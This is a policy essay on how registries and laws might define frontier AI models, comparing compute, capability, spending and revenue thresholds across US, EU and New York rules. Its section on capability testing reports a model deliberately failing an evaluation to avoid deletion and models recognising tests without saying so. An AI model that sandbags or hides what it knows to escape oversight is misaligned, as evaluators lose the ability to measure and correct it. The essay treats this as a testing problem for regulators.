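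The EU's rule is closer to the May version. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line if it is equally capable. The EU can therefore list an efficiently trained model without having to predict how fast training will improve.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold covers any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If the fraction is a tenth and the largest run used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, as Grok-3's did, the threshold is 4.6 × 10^25 operations. When someone completes a larger training run, the threshold rises.

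A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the list short, because it rises as models grow. According to Epoch AI, the number of notable models each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown by only about 11 percent a year. If that continues, there will be about 11 such models in 2030, when Epoch AI's middle projection has 235 models above the fixed line of 10^26. Part of that gap arises because the 235 is a running total and the 11 is for a single year. The list could still grow faster. In the aggressive scenario, in which many more companies can afford enormous runs, more than 50 models come near the frontier in 2030.

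Models leave the list without becoming any safer. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold takes about 18 months to pass a model that was once the largest. Grok-3 would have dropped out in August 2026 with the same abilities it had at release. If it could have helped someone make a pathogen in 2025, it could still do so, and the existence of larger models would not reduce that risk.

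This objection is weaker for some dangers. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when defenders have nothing as good. Once they have used newer models to find and fix the same flaws, the older model gives attackers less of an advantage. Attackers could probably also get similar help elsewhere before the 18 months were up, because on several general benchmarks the best open models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer chip have trailed the frontier by a year or less. Neither point does much to answer the objection for biological weapons, where better AI doesn't quickly produce better vaccines. The availability of open models is arguably also a reason to register them.

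Efficiency gains make the problem worse. If the line rises 4.6-fold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, a new model that only matches the ability of one exactly on the line a year earlier will need almost 14 times less compute than the new line. A careful, efficient developer could drop out of the registry because a rival had run an enormous, wasteful training job. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, a line at a tenth of that would exclude every Claude model trained with less than 10^26, however capable it was.

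Companies also don't disclose how large their training runs are, so a developer could not be sure where the threshold was before it started training, and knowing in advance was one of the best reasons for using compute. An official could solve this by publishing a number each year, but that number would still be too high to catch the efficient models. A regulator concerned about dangerous abilities would do better to keep a fixed, fairly low threshold and accept a longer list.

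Some developers are looking for a measure that takes account of better training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so improving that stage lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ enormously in what they can do.

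## Can tests of capability mark the boundary?

A capability threshold puts a model on the registry because of what it can do in tests, regardless of how much compute went into training it. Suppose a law covers any model that can break into a set of well-defended computer networks without human help. A developer who builds such a model with a tenth of the usual compute still has to register it. The small firm that distilled Alder's invented model, Heron, also has to register its copy if the copy passes the same test.

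A capability test measures ability directly, so it relies on one fewer proxy than a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that a definition based on capability should hold up better as training becomes more efficient. SB 1047's performance clause was meant to address the same problem.

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reported that these were the most common kind of threshold and recommended using compute only as a first filter. In principle, a law could instead set a limit on risk, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have data on how aircraft fail, and nobody has comparable data for AI. A capability test can also miss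 how people will use a model. The same hacking skill is more dangerous in a model anyone can download for free than in a product restricted to a hundred vetted engineers.

President Biden's 2023 order included a capability definition as well as a compute threshold. The definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The definition captured officials' concerns well, but developers could not use it to tell whether a particular model was covered. The order therefore based its reporting duties on the compute threshold until the Commerce Department could write more exact conditions.

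### From a test score to a legal duty

Developers generally can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, so a capability threshold is a poor trigger for duties that begin during training, such as New York's registration requirement. Testing partly trained versions would help, but the last stages of training can add a lot of ability.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark, or standard set of tasks, is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If two models would succeed at 95 and 97 percent of tasks in the long run, a test of 100 tasks can't reliably rank them, because chance typically moves each score by about two points. Saturation matters little for a fixed threshold of, say, 60 percent, since a model that scores 95 is clearly above it. It's a bigger problem for a registry that should hold only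 the leading models or identify a new level of danger. Officials then need harder tasks and have to decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold.

The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 percent in 10 attempts and 92 percent in 50. A law covering models that can complete half of a set of such tasks would therefore cover this model if the tester allowed 50 attempts, but not if the tester allowed only 10. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked and try again, so the higher figure may be closer to the real danger. Better scaffolding also raises the chance of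 success on each attempt.

A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but it may miss the ability if the tester stops too soon. This gives a developer who wants to stay off the registry a reason to test half-heartedly. A legal definition therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The paper also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

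A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, and these figures don't show how often Opus 4.6 underperformed. But a tester who relies on the model to mention its suspicions will miss most of them. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

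### Executive Order 14409

The US government now has a capability threshold but has kept it secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register assigns that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, in consultation with the White House's cyber and technology advisers and the head of the civilian cyber defence agency.

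Only cyber abilities count under the order, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, however large the model was.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Early access is meant to let partners, such as electricity companies, find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers have the same tool. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer.

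An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models.

The order disclaims any mandatory licence, so a developer can formally decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warned that there could be gaps if major developers stayed out, or if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or had too little time to identify the risks.

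Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House declined to release it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions. Gold also reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public did not know which models it covers.

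### One agency and a secret standard

The order leaves some doubt about the NSA director's role, because "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake if the same official sets the standard and applies it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

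Outside assessors could correct a bad test, but developers still wouldn't know where the threshold was.

Officials have good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A list of the hacking tasks they consider most dangerous would interest attackers. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar network. A developer who wanted to avoid designation could train a model to fail the tasks.

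Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups critical of the framework conceded in a letter to the president that national security may justify withholding some parts of it. They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, officials have published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that make a product subject to these controls, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. For AI, they could publish a threshold of compute or capability above which developers should expect a review, and keep the detailed tests secret. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for the review, after which the developer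 could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal.

A registry with penalties would need something like De Mooy's public threshold, because a court could hardly fine a developer for failing to register a model if the developer could not have known that the law covered it. In a voluntary scheme with a handful of companies, a developer who is unsure can ask the NSA.

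### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

The fullest argument that the framework is voluntary in name only is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by De Mooy, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress. Its first example is the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which came ten days after the order and, by De Mooy's count, shut the models down for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

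Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president would legally need authority from Congress to create a compulsory licence, and that the order invokes none. This doesn't refute the think tank's argument, because the pressure on companies came from export controls. A company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's product has a strong reason to agree when officials ask it to delay a launch.

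The GPT-5.6 launch looks like licensing, since OpenAI waited for permission and received it. But both cases happened before officials had finished the framework, so they are good evidence of what the administration was prepared to do in June and July but weaker evidence of how the framework has worked since. If the framework works as a licence, it lacks the published standard and route of appeal that doctors and drug manufacturers would expect.

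### How the EU can list a model below its compute line

The EU's AI Act uses both compute and capability. A model above the Act's compute line is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel.

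In making this decision, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations;
- its reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission could, for example, give weight to the number of users, because some harms grow with it. This is more flexible than a single test, and developers can see on a public list whether their models have been designated, whereas the NSA offers no such list. But a developer below the threshold can't work out in advance what the Commission will decide. The Commission also has to find out about the model, and it may not notice a small company's efficient model until many people are using it.

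The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. As the most advanced models improve, a new model that only matches last year's leaders may no longer qualify on capability, even if it could do as much damage as they could. Compute thresholds set relative to the largest training run have the same weakness.

### A proposal for a moving definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, treats this moving standard as an advantage. In August 2026, it argued that the American threshold of 10^26 had no strong technical basis and would burden harmless models with audits and reports while missing some dangerous ones. It also worried that the definitions in different laws would diverge.

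It proposes that Congress direct CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models under voluntary agreements, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. This has clear advantages over the executive order, because the risks would include mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, and a legal definition would have to be public. CAISI also has experience testing frontier models, although De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

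But the proposal leaves the hardest decisions to CAISI. It doesn't name a test, a passing score or a timetable for updates. The category is also supposed to stay small and to depend on dangerous capabilities, and these aims will conflict if many models become dangerous. Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim comes first.

### Covering what regulators do not yet understand

An epistemic definition covers a model while regulators don't yet know what it can do, and stops covering it once they do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new. According to the paper, an epistemic definition would let AI regulators deal with unforeseen dangers separately from those they can already measure, and would adjust automatically as they learned more.

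This suits a registry unusually well, because a registry already records what officials know. Each entry could list the abilities testers have examined, the scaffolding they used and the questions still open. When Alder registered Heron, the entry would be mostly blank. As results came in, Alder's duties could become lighter, which would give it a reason to help testers and share its own findings. If Alder later released scaffolding that let Heron work alone for a day, the old results would no longer describe the system people were using, and Heron could go back on the list of poorly understood models.

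The main difficulty is deciding when regulators understand a model well enough. The definition needs either a measurable proxy for how poorly a model is understood or an official authorized to classify models through a set procedure. Compute is the obvious proxy, since a record-breaking training run probably produces something new, but efficient training could produce something equally new with less compute. A procedure could require independent tests in specified fields, followed by a year of public use without a serious surprise. This procedure could still fail. Testers had evaluated Fable 5 before a company found a way around its guardrails, and a model that hides an ability in tests would look better understood than it was.

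Understanding a model also doesn't make it safe. If testers proved that Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a definition that covers only models whose capabilities are uncertain would remove Heron from the registry just when the case for controlling it was strongest. A workable version would move Heron to a second list, with duties that depend on what the tests found, but that list would need its own capability threshold.

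## Should the registry list developers instead of models?

Compute and capability thresholds both depend on measuring a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose looking at the developer instead, so that frontier AI law would apply to a company once it spends enough on AI research, whatever its models are like. New York registers companies and uses revenue to help decide which ones, but it has kept the compute threshold as well.

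### The case for regulating the company

They argue in part that legal tests based on traits of models go out of date. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Much of o1's ability came from computation done while answering, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Many people had expected a model much larger than GPT-4 instead. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train.

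Training compute has also become harder to count. If a developer uses one model to write practice problems for another, it is unclear whether the compute spent writing them should count towards the second model's total. Nor is it clear how to count a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or a model that keeps learning after release. A legislature could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and the same model could then be covered in one state and not in another.

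AI products also combine models. A developer can split a task among dozens of small models running in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume this is safer than using one large model. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable one without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker one with it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A registry that assessed models one at a time could miss this risk.

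Other risks arise inside the company before any release. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks. Regulators watch banks as well as their products, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. With drugs, regulators can review the product itself, because the manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. AI is closer to banking in this respect, since a developer can change a model while millions of people are using it.

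These are good reasons to place duties on the whole company, but they don't settle which companies should have them. A law could place the same duties on every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the problems of counting compute.

### A trigger based on research spending

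One proposal's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, meaning roughly those designed to match or exceed ordinary human reasoning. The wording is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

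By one estimate, only five to ten American firms are developing frontier systems. Those firms and their budgets change more slowly than their models do, so officials without technical training can keep track of them. A capability threshold also gives developers a reason to test their models half-heartedly, since a strong result could bring them under the law. A spending threshold weakens that incentive, because a developer whose budget already brings it under the law has less to lose by testing thoroughly.

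The main difficulty is deciding which spending counts. A company could argue that half its research budget went on narrow systems, or on making existing products cheaper to run. Revenue is easier to check, because an accountant can add it up without deciding what each project was for.

### How New York came to use revenue

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, put its duties on large developers. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The spending condition added little, because an ordinary model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million.

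The condition mattered mainly for distilled models, which had their own minimum cost of $5 million. A firm that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have needed to make 17 to become a large developer. The Act's rule on distillation therefore did little about cheap copies made by small firms.

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless California's law replaced its entire text (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The compromise kept several of New York's own provisions. The March 2026 amendment replaced the test of $100 million in compute costs with one of more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in California's SB 53 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Morrison Foerster points out that this narrowed the group of developers that count as large. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties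 to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the 2025 text allowed $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York therefore has two tiers of companies. Those that cross the compute threshold are in the lower tier, and those that also cross the revenue threshold are in the upper tier and must register. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are in neither tier, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

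So compute still determines whether the Act applies. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under it if each of its models took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

Other legislators have also focused on large developers. Illinois passed a law regulating them in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in the US House would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

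### Three companies at the revenue line

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, spends $600 million a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has no product yet, and its revenue is $10 million. Under New York State Senate Bill 8828, the amended Act, this laboratory is in the lower tier. It doesn't have to register, write a safety framework or tell the state about risks from using the model internally. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes the model available to outsiders. It must still report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general's fines don't apply to it. This is a serious gap, because having no customers doesn't make a laboratory's model harder to steal.

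StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in late October 2026 would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. The laboratory would qualify, having spent $1.8 billion in that time. Covered developers would also have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, a duty that fits a company much better than a single model.

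Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for its own staff in New York. All the bank's revenue counts, including interest on mortgages, so it is a large frontier developer. It must register and meet the Act's duties on internal use.

But the bank doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because the amended Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The 2025 text counted a developer's own use as deployment and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment dropped that prohibition. Neither text would likely cover the bank if its model were trained only on market prices and could only trade. The amended Act covers only models with broad training data and a wide range of uses, and the trading model would probably cost too little to meet the 2025 test.

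Suppose a foreign company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The company and its affiliates earn $700 million a year, none of it in New York. The amended Act applies to models operating at least partly in the state, and it doesn't limit the revenue test to sales there. So once someone in Buffalo runs the model, the company appears to have the full duties of a large frontier developer. For registration, a court might still have to decide whether putting the weights on a foreign server counts as deploying the model in New York. California's law has no express territorial limit, according to Morrison Foerster, so it may apply abroad more easily.

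New York would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the state, and it couldn't simply transfer the duties to local users. Even a New York firm that trained the downloaded model further would probably not be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use. Many foreign models, such as China's Qwen-2.5 72B, also fall below the compute threshold.

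The choice of company test changes the result for all three, assuming that each training run cost more than $100 million and that the models operate in New York:

| Developer | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | RAISE Act 2.0 spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory spending $600 million a year | Large developer | Lower tier | Not covered | Covered |
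| Bank spending $300 million over three years | Large developer | Large developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign company spending $400 million a year | Large developer | Large developer | Not covered | Covered |

The sample trigger covers none of the three because it requires spending of $1 billion in a single year. A threshold of $350 million a year would cover the laboratory and the foreign company. A legislature could cover the bank, which spends an average of $100 million a year, only by setting the threshold low enough to include many more small developers.

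### Is a large company a dangerous one?

A company can be large without building anything dangerous, and a bank's mortgage income doesn't indicate what its AI model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law routinely uses proxies, and that a high spending threshold focuses regulators' limited attention on the companies most likely to build the most capable systems. It also spares start-ups the cost of compliance.

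This reply works better for research spending than for revenue. Developers generally have to spend heavily to train the largest models, but they can do so before they have any customers. Revenue, like SB 1047's cost floor, mainly indicates what a company can afford. That may justify giving richer companies more duties, but low revenue is a weak reason to leave a well-funded laboratory off the registry.

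Revenue thresholds also take effect late. New York uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that released its first product in February 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would not have to register until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid much of this delay by counting planned spending.

### Can a company restructure to avoid the test?

A developer could try to split itself into several companies, each below the threshold. But New York counts the revenue of every affiliate, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If Alder, the invented developer of Heron, moved its researchers into a subsidiary with no sales, the parent company's sales would still count. The Act also treats a group "acting in concert" as one person, so two sister companies that each did half of a training run would probably count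 as one developer.

The affiliate rule applies only where there is control. If a cloud company owned 30 percent of a laboratory without controlling it, the cloud company's revenue wouldn't count, even if the company supplied most of the laboratory's money and chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators can already deal with artificial corporate structures. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, for instance, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. Evasion should also be easier to spot in an industry with so few frontier developers. I expect these rules to stop most crude attempts to split a company, but they don't cover a small firm that is genuinely independent.

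### What if a small developer reaches the frontier cheaply?

Independent small firms are the harder problem, because training costs keep falling. The firm that distilled Heron with 10^24 operations would be outside both of New York's tiers and any test based on a billion dollars of spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would keep creating new risks. They admit they have no very good answer for how to handle everyone else. If only a few smaller firms had a particular dangerous ability, a separate set of rules for those firms might work. If many did, governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.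 They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

A combined test could reduce the gap if developers had to meet only one of its conditions, rather than both as in New York. The registry could list any developer that either spends heavily on AI research or has a model that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities. The spending condition would cover large companies before they finished a model. The capability condition would cover the firm that distilled Heron, if officials found the firm and someone tested its copy.

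### Which version did anyone review?

A list of developers can't show which version of which model someone has reviewed. Suppose outside evaluators test Alder's model Heron in March and Alder updates it in June. A hospital that wants to buy Heron in July needs to know whether the March results still apply. New York's list would confirm only that Alder had registered. Alder's published reports might help, but the June update might be too small to require a new one.

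Ball and Ramakrishnan see an advantage in not having to define what counts as a new model. They suggest that a developer could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. It could also report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious new risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Alder would probably have to report the scaffolding that let Heron work unattended for a day, which the McKernon proposal could miss. This is a better way to decide when a company must report, but the hospital still needs to match a test result to a product.

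A registry could list both developers and models. Each company would be a main entry and carry the legal duties, with its model versions listed underneath. Each version would have a release date and a record of who had tested it, when and with what scaffolding. Developers could use their own version names, so the law wouldn't need to define what counts as a new model just to keep the list. New York's oversight office could probably require this under its existing powers.

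## Who may move the threshold, and how quickly?

A threshold set in compute, test scores or money is likely to need changing within a few years. A legislature can write the number into a statute, so that only the legislature can change it, or let an agency set it by regulation. It can also let officials or experts designate particular models, or write a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically.

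A threshold written into a statute has the most democratic legitimacy because elected representatives voted for it, and a company can't argue in court that officials exceeded their powers by setting it. Amending a statute is usually slow, although New York replaced the text of its RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that an agency can generally act faster than a legislature and knows more about the technology. But an agency has only the powers the legislature gave it, and companies can sue if they think it has exceeded them.

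Designation is the quickest way to cover one unusual model, because the rule for all the others stays the same. But developers can't easily predict it, and a company singled out has a strong reason to challenge the decision.

Someone has to supply the facts even when a threshold moves by a formula that should need no new decision. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any closed model weaker than the best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone could download, because a spy would gain little by stealing it. Each stronger open model would have raised the threshold automatically once the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had judged how strong it was. A foreign company could also have loosened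 the American rule by publishing a better model. The next administration abandoned the rule before anyone could see how well the formula worked.

### The supercomputer limit

The same agency has spent decades adjusting another limit based on computing power. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export a computer that exceeded a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. That limit applied to a machine's speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

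In 1992 the limit was 195 MTOPS. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress. If the limit had stayed at 195, companies would have needed a licence to export an ordinary office computer. Officials raised it repeatedly instead. From 1996 they set different limits for different groups of countries, and the later figures here are for the group that included China and Russia:

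| Date announced | Limit in MTOPS | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All, with a separate limit under an agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
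| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which is roughly a doubling every year.

Raising the limit did not stop buyers from linking many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a machine well above it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One Indian facility that the US government suspected of links to weapons programmes was advertising its own cluster design. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so the controls may still have hindered less skilled buyers. But government experts and the industry agreed that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed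 a licence. A registry faces the same problem when small AI models, each below its threshold, are combined.

MTOPS also measured the wrong kind of work. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had come to perform in bulk for multimedia, so it could overstate those processors' scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. It arguably understated the power of vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which the government considered more important for national security.

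The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced the metric on 24 April 2006. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second (teraflops), and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted" teraflops, which a vector computer reached at about 0.83 teraflops and any other computer at 2.5.

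In November 1995, more than ten years before MTOPS was replaced, a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that it was a poor benchmark. The delay was partly because there was no good alternative. Officials could have counted processors, but the industry didn't agree on what a processor was. Other formulas needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The 2006 metric has lasted much longer, but officials have still had to keep raising the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, which the governments involved expected to be enough for only "a few years". The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on this increase in December 2021, and it took effect in the United States 15 months later,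 on 14 March 2023. An increase agreed in December 2002 took a year, according to the bureau's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### What Congress got for slowing it down

Congress tried to have these changes made more carefully. A defence act for 1998 required the president to send Congress a report before raising the limit for sensitive countries, and then to wait six months, later reduced to 60 days. The report had to cover how available such computers were abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security.

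GAO found the two reports of 2000 inadequate because they discussed only selected military uses and left out clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new metric didn't fully meet the law's requirements either. The increases went ahead anyway, so Congress had delayed the changes without getting the analysis it asked for. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but the statute required him to keep them, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law.

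The 1998 act also referred to the old metric by name. Shortly before the switch, McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that a new metric might need congressional approval. The president sent Congress the usual report, and the agency changed the metric by regulation. In 2023 the agency was still reporting under a law that refers to "composite theoretical performance", the formula it had dropped 17 years earlier. This probably caused little trouble because the 2006 rule freed many computers from control, which gave exporters little reason to sue. An AI developer brought under a law by a change of metric would have a much stronger reason to sue.

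### Why an American agency can't simply change the number

A US agency that wants to amend a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. This process, called notice and comment, takes several months to several years. For rules with large economic effects, a White House office called OIRA also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

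Suppose changing the threshold takes 18 months, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 operations when officials began drafting would take about 1.9 × 10^25 when the rule took effect, so a new threshold based on the evidence at the start would already be about five times too high.

To shorten this process, an agency can skip some or all of notice and comment for "good cause", for instance if the usual procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. OIRA can also waive its own review. Congress can set deadlines or exempt a particular kind of update. American drug law, for example, has an emergency procedure for listing a dangerous new substance.

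Lawsuits are harder to plan for. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower wasn't small. The court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would choose the definition it thought fit the statute better, and the manufacturers might win.

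*Loper Bright* matters much less if Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. The risk arises when a statute only implies that power. For example, if a federal law copied SB 1047's performance clause and an agency announced how much compute a model would need in 2028 to match the 2024 standard, a developer could argue that Congress had never authorised the agency to set the figure.

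### A power over the number may not cover the metric

Even an express power can be too narrow. If a statute lets an agency "update the compute threshold", the agency can replace 10^26 with another compute figure, but it probably can't replace compute with a hacking test or pretraining loss. The final version of SB 1047, for example, would have let a state agency, starting in 2027, change the compute figures but not the $100 million cost floor.

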